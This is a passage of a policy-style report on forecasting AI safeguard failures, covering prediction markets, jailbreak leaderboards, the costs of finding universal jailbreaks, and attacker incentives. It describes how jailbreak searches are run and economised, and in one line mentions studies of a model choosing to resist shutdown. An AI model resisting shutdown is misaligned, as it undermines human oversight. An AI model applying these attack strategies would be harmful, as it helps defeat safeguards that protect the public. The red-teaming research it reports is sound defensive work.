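| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
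|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was close on mathematics and research, and furthest off on cybersecurity. Epoch AI read the explanations a few dozen participants gave and found two likely causes of the cybersecurity miss. Some participants had not extended the trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability because they might draw scrutiny.

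Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65 percent for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts had an average log score of −0.03, slightly worse than a forecast of 50 percent on every question would have earned. Three questions are too few to show much about accuracy. The largest error was on the weapons question, where many participants argued correctly that models would not invent truly new threats but overlooked the help models could give to people with only basic training.

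Better forecasters made the same kind of mistake over a longer period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of accurate predictions, and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

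If crowds still underestimate the pace of progress, they will tend to overestimate what an attack will cost a year from now, because AI tools make attacks cheaper. It is less clear whether they will overestimate how long safeguards last, since the same tools help developers find and fix flaws.

### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved quickly. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than forecasting 50 percent on every question, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). A year later, a group of 12 models showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people.

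*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with Kalshi's market prices on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. Each model received the same news reports and the current market prices. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was also better calibrated than the market, but betting a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents on average.

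The models were more accurate than the market when an event was far off and less accurate as it approached, because traders reacted faster to news. This is encouraging for a developer that wants a forecast months ahead, but 76 percent of the events were in sports, which has plentiful statistics and clear rules for deciding the winner.

Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and its best human forecasters, called Pros. In mid-2025, a team of the ten best bots scored −20 against the Pros, meaning it typically gave about 18 percent less probability to what happened than the Pros did. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer season it was −0.26, which is statistically a tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 1, 2026). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

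Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, another forecasting test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting, but the institute had already acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

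A different criticism, which matters more for thin markets, is that half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction sites, and forecasters see the site's price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether they improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and the leading AI system, from the company Cassi, came closest to beating it.

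ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without access to the market price. On an index where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' apparent skill therefore came from the human traders who set the price.

### AI traders in a thin market

AI traders could still solve one problem that has held back security markets. Correcting a wrong price earns too little to repay a person's time. Mira, the tester in the earlier example, could expect $26 for moving Heron's price from 30 to 20 percent. That was poor pay for 100 hours of work, but it would be a good return for a bot that reads the public evidence for $1. Bots could also trade on the technical questions that people tend to skip, and might have detected the conflicting criteria behind Manifold's 83 percent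 forecast for a jailbreak-resistant open model.

The gain comes only once, though. After the first bot has moved the price to 20 percent, a hundred copies with the same estimate have no reason to move it further. If the true chance was 30 percent all along, the first bot will lose $28 on average, and the copies won't correct its mistake. In the summer contest, the team of ten bots tied with the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12. A price backed by many bots can be closer to the forecast of two or three underlying models than to that of a crowd.

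A thin market also lacks the reliable price that bots use elsewhere. If a sponsor opens Heron's contract at 50 percent and every bot treats that price as informative, it will stay near 50 percent. The sponsor could reduce this risk by asking several different AI systems for forecasts before showing them any price, then opening the market at the median forecast.

Forecasting habits that work well on general questions may mislead bots about safeguards. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible on a site where 70 percent of questions resolve No. On the day a model is released, the status quo is an unbroken safeguard, so a bot that followed this advice would lean towards predicting that the safeguard will hold, even though most safeguards eventually fail.

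If a bot only reads the news, its forecasts can't account for a jailbreak that its finder has kept secret. It can summarise public information, which on the day of release may be little more than the developer's account of its tests. A bot that could attack a copy of Heron before trading would have its own evidence.

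## Forecasts from direct testing

A developer can learn how strong its safeguard is by attacking it. A market is worth paying for only if its price adds information beyond what those attacks have already shown. Several groups now turn test results into forecasts in dollars, hours or success rates, and traders would have to beat those forecasts.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The attacks targeted the safeguards of four leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

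Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the team filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept it only if it worked on at least four. It then had to work on half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75 percent of the domain's full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
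|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total cost for the random search of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

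The team also tested three older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, while Grok 4.3 had many. A simple forecast that each company's new model would do about as well as its last one would have correctly identified which new models had universal jailbreaks. It would have missed changes in individual domains, though. With expert guidance, the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

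### From test results to a cost

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the average cost of finding 63 can mislead. If all 63 are small variations on one idea, a searcher who misses that idea finds nothing. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost of finding a first universal jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for one query. The number of candidates tried depends on what share of them work. If 10 in 1,000 do, an attacker who picks at random will try about 100 before finding one that works.

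The team then raises that number if the successful attacks resemble each other. It measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to every attack. The correction is 1, which changes nothing, when the successful attacks don't overlap, and it grows as they overlap more.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how carefully the attacker checks. In the team's model, a sensible attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining candidates on 103. With 103 requests, an attacker can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent.

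Suppose an attempt on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, costs 5 cents, 10 in 1,000 attacks work, and overlap doubles the search to 200 candidates. If the first check takes 8 attempts and the one candidate in ten that survives it gets 95 more, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average. The expected cost is $0.05 × 200 × 17.5 = $175. An attacker who skipped the first check and made all 103 attempts on every candidate would spend $1,030.

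By this method, a universal jailbreak in four of the five domains costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found none in biology for either model. The models' ranking by cost stayed the same under every setting the team tried, even when the dollar amounts changed severalfold.

The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average cost of a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, the lowest of any domain, while the formula puts it at $206, the highest of the four. A contract on which domain will cost the least to jailbreak could therefore settle differently depending on the method used.

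Like Schechter's cost to break, these figures are expected costs, but Schechter meant the cost to the best-placed attacker, while FAR.AI's attacker has the team's tools and picks attacks at random. The summary also warns that the dollar figures should be read as a measure of difficulty, not as market prices.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no working attacks still gives an upper limit on how common they are, as the hours without a break did for Anthropic's prototype. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the team can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one that does. Putting that limit into the formula gives a lower bound of about $14,200.

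The bound is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology safeguards of the two weak models. It reflects how long the team searched, so twice as many failed attacks would roughly double it. The bound also stays the same whether or not the attacker uses the quick first check. This is odd because that check cut the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102. An efficient attacker's true minimum cost may be well below $14,200.

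Even taken at face value, the bound allows a wide range of forecasts. If breaks occur at a constant rate per dollar spent, attackers who spend a combined $10,000 have at most a 51 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak this way. If they spend $50,000, the limit is 97 percent. The true chance could be close to zero in both cases.

### The grader's mistakes

An automated grader decided whether each answer was a successful jailbreak. Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand. It had wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the unsuccessful answers as successful and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones.

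The false positives hardly matter, because a useless attack would almost never reach 75 percent by luck. The misses matter more, because at these rates a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent on average and fail the final stage. A jailbreak would have to work on 98 percent of requests to average 75 percent.

In biology the grader missed a third of the true successes, so a perfect jailbreak would score 67 percent on average and pass the final stage only about 8 percent of the time. That 8 percent estimate is probably too low. The team found biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the grader presumably misses fewer answers when a jailbreak works very well. Still, the grader's misses weaken the evidence that the four models with no recorded biology jailbreaks are robust.

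Grading errors are less likely to explain the strong models' clean records. The hand check included 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the team counted none as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also argue that the misses do not change how the models compare.

### Whether cheap attacks predict expert ones

The most useful result for forecasting comes from the two weak models, each tested in five domains. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of model and domain by how often random attacks succeeded, and again by how often expert-guided attacks did. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Moving every item in a list of ten by one place would give about the same correlation.

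So a developer could, with little effort, run a random search to learn which of its domains an expert would find easiest. A market that only produced the same ranking would give the developer no new information.

The random search was much worse at predicting how often experts would succeed. Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6 to 77 percent for Grok 4.5, and from 2 to 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search made Gemini look three and a half times as strong as Grok by this measure, but expert guidance found well over half as many jailbreaks for Gemini as for Grok. The random and expert-guided attacks also came from the same 67 techniques and went through the same grader, so their rankings should agree more than rankings from two independent tests would.

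A bigger limit is that the study left out adaptive attacks. The team says these can work especially well against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but are too expensive to run at this scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and used a panel of three AI judges to confirm each success. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. These successes were on single requests, so they do not contradict FAR.AI's finding that neither model had a universal jailbreak. But they mean that the ranking from fixed attacks may not hold for the attacks a strong model most needs to resist.

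Developers can run their own tests with adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists as the attacker gets more attempts, and counts a defence as successful only if every attempt fails. OpenAI used attackers that were not used to train the model, which makes the results a better guide to how it would resist new ones. Astra did better than earlier models, but it was tested without the classifiers that protect it in public use.

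### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of a safeguard by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. On biological requests, the experts broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the second.

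A fortyfold rise in six months would be a doubling about every five weeks. If that continued, the next comparable model would take nearly 300 hours. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison may partly reflect which models the Institute chose. Davies, who leads this work, calls time a rough metric and says that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. For one model, biological requests took five hours and other harmful requests about 10 minutes.

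Later results don't show the trend continuing, although they come from a different domain. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of the model's successor, GPT-5.6. The Institute still found some within hours when it tested GPT-5.6 before release, though some of OpenAI's search may have come after those tests.

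Two good tests of GPT-5.5 also disagreed widely. FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak in any domain, but the Institute found one in six hours. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost $600, compared with the $14,200 implied for GPT-5.6 Sol by a search that also found none. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI updated the safeguards after the Institute's test and before FAR.AI's, and the Institute's staff have years of practice and close access. Still, a forecaster who had seen only FAR.AI's result would probably have been far too confident in the safeguards.

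### Predicting success from capability

The forecasts so far require someone to attack the target model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an attack's success from how capable the attacker and the target are. Their attackers were language models with the safety training removed. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25 attempts per request.

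They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. To compare two scores, they converted each into log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. Calling this gap δ, their median curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73δ − 0.79)).

An attacker as capable as its target has δ = 0 and succeeds on about 31 percent of requests. If the attacker scores 60 percent and the target 80 percent, δ is −0.98 and the success rate falls to about 8 percent. If the scores are reversed, the success rate is about 71 percent.

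The curve can also forecast how much easier a safeguard will be to defeat as attacking models improve. Suppose Heron scores 80 percent and the best attacking model that anyone can download scores 70 percent. The curve predicts that 15 percent of attacks will succeed. If a new downloadable model scores 85 percent, the predicted rate rises to 45 percent, even though Heron has not changed. A developer could use this to decide when to repeat its tests.

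To check the method on new cases, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, and applied it to closed models from Google and OpenAI, where its predictions were close. But four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores implied, and the team left them out of the median curve. The curve would also give the same forecast for two equally capable models even if their developers had put very different amounts of work into safety.

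Reliance on capability seems to be the main weakness of these forecasts for anyone comparing leading models. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained only about 10 percent of the differences in how well models resisted human attackers in a public competition. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' deliberate effort. The four flagship models FAR.AI tested differ more than a hundredfold in the cost of a jailbreak, which would be hard to explain by capability alone. These results can be consistent with those of Panfilov and colleagues, who compared models from very weak to very strong and also varied the attacker, whereas a bettor mostly wants to tell apart models released in the same few months.

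### Extrapolating rare failures

A safeguard that blocks a thousand harmful queries may still fail on the ten-thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from samples that contain none. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that it almost always refuses may still succeed once in a million tries. Measuring that small probability for every query gives much more information than recording only that each one failed.

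The method uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the sample. Jones and colleagues found that as the number of queries n grows, the success probability Q of the most dangerous query tends to rise, with −ln Q shrinking by about the same factor for each tenfold increase in n.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. If Q is the worst query's success rate, −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to success rates of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. The developer could therefore forecast that somebody will find a query that works fairly often, even though no query in testing had a success rate above 1 in 10,000.

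Jones and colleagues tested this by making forecasts for up to 90,000 queries they had set aside. With a sample of 900 queries, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were. The method overestimated safety in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72 percent. In a smaller and more realistic test, its predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

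If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten and it predicts that the best jailbreak will succeed 3 percent of the time, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 30 percent. The outcome of a contract on whether the rate exceeds 10 percent would still be uncertain. But such a forecast is much better than none, and a developer can make it before release.

The team also forecast when a model would choose a harmful action, such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 sets of instructions. The average error was only 5 percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence of whether it would evade a monitor during real work.

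The main assumption is that future queries resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues modelled attackers who don't adapt. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have been too expensive. An attacker who learns from each refusal draws from a different set of queries, so the curve may not apply.

### Scoring known flaws in software

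Software security already uses a statistical forecast daily. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit each flaw in the public CVE list in the next 30 days. Its developers train the system on records of past attacks and facts about each flaw, such as whether exploit code is public, then test it on attacks from a later period.

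New outcomes arrive every month for thousands of flaws, so anyone can check the forecasts' calibration. A market in individual flaws would have to beat a free forecast that updates daily, and most flaws would attract no traders.

AI safeguards have nothing comparable. There are only a few dozen leading models, their safeguards change often, and developers hold most of the records of attacks. The system also starts from known flaws, while a developer usually worries about a jailbreak that nobody has found. The closest equivalent would be a forecast of which known jailbreaks will work on the next model. A company with a large catalogue of jailbreaks, such as 0DIN, could make such forecasts by testing every entry on each new model and checking its predictions on the model after that.

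### What traders could add

None of these methods predicts how many people will attack a model, but traders pricing a contract on Heron have to consider that number. A trader who knows that a red-teaming contest is about to add Heron to its targets has good reason to raise the forecast, even if the test results stay the same.

Markets can also draw on private knowledge. A specialist may have a working method that no test includes, or may have noticed that a new class of attack works on three similar models. An employee may know that the developer will replace a classifier next week, which would make last month's test out of date.

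Traders might also be better at weighing tests that disagree. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.5 suggested a strong safeguard, while the Institute's result suggested one that could be defeated with six hours of work. There is no formula for weighting the two results when a contract depends on what the public will do by June 30, so someone has to judge whether the likely attackers are more like a random search or the Institute's experts.

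A sponsor could measure how much this judgement improves on testing by opening the market at the best forecast from testing and later comparing the log scores of that forecast and the market's. Suppose testing gives Heron a 30 percent chance of being broken and traders move the price to 45 percent. The market's score will be 0.58 higher than the testing forecast's if Heron is broken and 0.35 lower if it survives. If the true chance is 45 percent, the market's score will be 0.07 higher on average.

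That gain would be hard to detect. If the two forecasts were the same each time, the market's average lead would reach twice its margin of error only after about 170 contracts had settled. No developer releases models that often, so several developers would have to pool their results.

The sponsor should also compare the cost of a market with that of more testing. The automated market maker described earlier could cost its sponsor up to $693 on one contract. FAR.AI's random search cost several thousand dollars per model, but it also showed which domains were weak and produced working attacks that the developer could defend against.

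## How the money changes behaviour

Some people who could bet on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could also break it, and a bet on "broken" would give them a reason to try. Bounties also have side effects because they pay for reports, which people can produce without making anyone safer.

### A market that doubles as a bounty

Under the automated market maker described earlier, a trader who raises the price of "broken" from p to q gains b ln(q/p) if the break happens. Someone who is sure of the break can keep buying until q is almost 1, so the largest possible gain is b ln(1/p).

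| Price of "broken" | Largest gain if b is $1,000 | Largest gain if b is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $693 | $6,931 |
| 30% | $1,204 | $12,040 |
| 10% | $2,303 | $23,026 |
| 1% | $4,605 | $46,052 |

A subsidised market is therefore also a bounty, and the bounty grows as traders become more confident in the safeguard. The sponsor pays only part of it. If the market opened at 50 percent with b at $10,000 and traders pushed the price down to 10 percent, the sponsor would pay about $6,900 of the $23,000 bounty. The traders who had bought "survives" would lose the other $16,100.

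Let c be the expected cost of finding a break. An attack is worth the effort if b ln(1/p) is greater than c, which is the same as

p < e^(−c/b).

If c is $20,000 and b is $10,000, the threshold is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. At a price of 12 percent the attacker could gain $21,200, enough to cover the cost, but at 15 percent the gain would be $19,000, which is too little.

This calculation assumes that the judge is certain to confirm the break in time, that no rival trades on it first, and that the attacker is risk-neutral and has enough money. If the judge has only an 80 percent chance of confirming the break in time, the attacker should stop buying when the price reaches 80 percent. The expected gain from a starting price of 10 percent then drops from $23,000 to about $13,600, and the threshold drops from 13.5 to 4.4 percent. If a rival has found the same jailbreak and already pushed the price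 to 60 percent, the attacker could gain at most $5,100. An attacker with only $5,000 to stake could still gain about $15,100 from a starting price of 10 percent.

An attacker who bets may also be able to claim a bounty. If Heron's developer offers $25,000, the same person can buy "broken", report the jailbreak and collect both the bounty and the winnings. Anyone estimating the cost of an attack from an unclaimed bounty should therefore add what a finder could have won by betting.

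Whether a market is large enough to attract attacks depends on how much the safeguard costs to break. Even with b at $1,000, a market at any price below 94 percent would pay more than the $58 that FAR.AI's random search needed, on average, to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. If a model cost $20,000 to break, the same market would not attract anyone who only wanted its money.

A sponsor could keep b small for this reason, but a small market pays very little for honest testing. If "broken" traded at 30 percent and the market were large enough to pay Mira, the professional tester from the earlier example, $100 an hour for finding nothing, it would also pay up to $468,000 to whoever broke Heron.

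Traders who understand the threshold should not let the price stay below it while capable attackers are watching. If b is $10,000 and the price stays at 10 percent for a month, that is some evidence that a break costs more than $23,000, though it is open to the same doubts as an unclaimed bounty. But if the low price attracts an attacker, the market has changed the probability of a break, which it was supposed to measure.

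### Betting first and attacking afterwards

A betting contract on whether a safeguard will be broken pays out however the break happens. A developer might still welcome the attackers such a market attracts if they reported what they found. Dan Guido, commenting on a 2008 post on Shostack + Friends Blog, imagined a programmer who works out how to exploit a flaw and bets that a company using the software will suffer a breach. Once enough people have bet against a breach, the programmer either discloses the flaw anonymously or gives it to a criminal. Adam Shostack replied that the market was working, because it rewarded people for sharing information, and questioned the ethics of keeping everything secret.

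Shostack's reply covers the programmer who discloses the flaw, but not the one who helps a criminal. A sponsor can partly separate the two by how it words the contract. If the contract pays only for a jailbreak that the judge received privately, publishing the method or using it in an attack adds nothing to the payout. If the contract settles on press reports, the payout depends on publicity.

Traders can also tamper with the source that settles a contract. Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, warns that traders may profit from inflating public rankings, including those of AI models, without the ranking's owner knowing that a market exists. A contract that settled on a public leaderboard of safeguards could give traders a reason to distort it.

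*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models traders who can influence the event they bet on. Its example is a market inside a company on whether a project will finish on time. Traders with different opinions bet for or against success, and can then spend effort helping or hindering the project to shift the log-odds of success in their favour. Much of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

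When two equally cautious traders push in opposite directions, their efforts don't fully cancel. The net effect is to make the event more likely when its price is below 50 percent and less likely when it is above, because the same push on the log-odds changes a probability near 50 percent more than one near zero. Suppose one trader thinks Heron has a 10 percent chance of being broken and another thinks 3 percent. A push of 0.5 raises the first trader's estimate to 15.5 percent, while an equal push the other way lowers the second's only to 1.8 percent. The first trader has more to gain from pushing, so pushes harder.

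In this model, traders' push on the outcome is never strong enough to move the price past 50 percent, and the price remains a sensible probability once it includes their interference. But these results depend on a convenient assumption about how people treat risk, and the model also assumes that helping a safeguard is as easy as hindering it. Someone who bets against Heron can attack it, while most people who bet on its survival can do nothing to strengthen it. Traders in a market on a safeguard would therefore probably push harder towards failure than the model implies.

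Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* models a market in which some people can decide the outcome but might not trade. It finds two types of equilibrium, depending on how likely those people are to trade. For Heron, the result would depend on how many of the people who can break it also trade.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, showed that a sponsor can pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to cause harm, but that doing so is expensive. If a sponsor pays each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error, someone who forecasts a 90 percent chance that the safeguard Heron will be broken earns $990 if it is and $190 if it isn't. That person gains $800 by breaking it. If the sponsor also pays every forecaster $1,000 if Heron survives, the same person earns $1,190 when it survives and still $990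 when it is broken, and so has no financial reason to attack. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, forecasters still expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

The sponsor has to offer the bonus to every forecaster who might break Heron, so with 200 forecasters it would owe $200,000 in bonuses if the safeguard held. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, a harmless scheme for n forecasters costs roughly n times as much as an ordinary one.

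### Waiting for a better price

A market can also reward someone for keeping a jailbreak secret. Suppose Jonas finds a universal jailbreak of Heron while "broken" trades at 50 percent and b is $10,000. If he acts immediately, he can gain up to $6,931. If he waits and the price falls to 10 percent over the next three months, he can gain up to $23,026. Waiting is better if he sees more than a 30 percent chance that the price will fall that far before anyone else finds a break.

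Meanwhile, Heron stays vulnerable, and the forecast gets worse because the person who knows most is silent. The risk that somebody else will find the same attack first may be modest, judging by Ozment's count of repeat reports to Microsoft.

In an earlier discussion on Shostack + Friends Blog, Guido described someone with ten undisclosed flaws in the Firefox browser who releases them one at a time and bets before each release. The later bets would earn less than the first, because the price should rise after the first break. If the price is 10 percent before the first bet and 60 percent before each of the other nine, the ten bets earn at most about $69,000 with the liquidity parameter b at $10,000. A bounty of $25,000 for each distinct flaw would pay $250,000 at once, so a developer could make hoarding unattractive by paying for every new method. If the bounty pays only the first finder,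 the holder can make money from the other nine flaws only by betting on them or selling them to a criminal.

Bounties also give finders reasons to wait. A finder who had guessed that OpenAI would double its reward for GPT-5.5 would have done better to wait if there was at least an even chance that the method would still work and the prize would still be unclaimed.

### Staff with inside knowledge

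A developer's employees know which jailbreaks the company has not yet fixed and when it will replace a classifier. Guido's list of possible traders also included a company's auditors and the employees of a firm that buys flaws.

Staff at AI companies have already bet on their employers. Early in 2026, OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the person or describe the trades. Its policy explicitly bars staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

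The problem may extend beyond one employee. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on features such as account age, trading history and bet size. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 brand-new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. These patterns are suspicious but do not prove that the traders were insiders, since someone following rumours might also open a new account just before a launch.

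On May 27, 2026, American authorities charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Spagnuolo made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Fortune (2026) reported that the bets were on the most searched-for people of 2025, and that Spagnuolo allegedly used Google's "Year in Search" data before it was public. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

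The law firm Debevoise called this the first such case against an employee of a public company. Its *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) concludes that the government's legal theory covers corporate secrets as well as official ones. An unfixed jailbreak would presumably be a corporate secret.

Courts have not settled the theory. A month before the Google case, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke had helped plan the operation, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026). His trial was due to open in New York in December 2026. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the trial will also have to address whether such a bet is a "swap",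 a type of financial contract that American commodities law covers.

Even if prosecutors win both cases, an independent jailbreaker might be free to trade. The Google charges rest on the claim that Spagnuolo misused an employer's information. Someone who finds a jailbreak alone has not misused an employer's information. A bounty participant who had signed a confidentiality agreement would be closer to Spagnuolo's position.

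The platforms also have their own rules. In February 2026 Kalshi announced a $20,000 fine and a two-year suspension for a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast. The editor had traded about $4,000 on MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success, Fortune (2026) reported. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

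A fine of that size would not deter everyone. Suppose an engineer could gain $23,000 by buying "broken" and then quietly leaving a known weakness in place. If the only penalty were losing the gain and paying $20,000, the engineer would expect to profit unless the platform caught more than about 54 percent of such trades. Dismissal and prosecution are much more serious, but an anonymous account makes them less likely.

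Letting insiders trade might show a government deciding whether to allow a release what the developer's engineers really think. Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets add a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But if the developer sponsors the market, it pays for information that its own staff already have. It could get the same information for less by asking them privately and protecting those who bring bad news. Outside traders may also leave if they expect to lose to insiders, and the market would then lose their knowledge.

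### Prices that help attackers or flatter developers

Criminals can also learn from the market's prices. If the price of "survives" falls from 70 to 30 cents overnight, an attacker can infer that somebody has probably found a way into Heron, and that looking for flaws in Heron may be more rewarding than looking for them in its rivals. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same problem with bets on military operations.

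Public test results, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, already show which models are weak, so the price of an ordinary yes-or-no contract adds little. A sudden price change reveals more, as do contracts that split the question by class of attack. If only the price for adaptive attacks jumps, an attacker knows what sort of method to look for. The developer sees the same jump, but has to repair the flaw and test the repair as well as find it.

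Developers are tempted to do the opposite and make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose "broken" trades at 30 percent, which is the true probability, and b is $1,000. Heron's developer can push the price down to 10 percent by spending $1,099 on "survives". It loses all of that if somebody breaks Heron and gains $251 if nobody does. Its average loss is about $154, which is very little to pay for a forecast that makes Heron look a third as likely to be broken.

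Another trader could expect to earn the same $154 by pushing the price back to 30 percent. In a busy market somebody would, and the developer would have wasted its money. If there were only six traders, $154 might not be enough to interest any of them, although a bot could make the trade for less.

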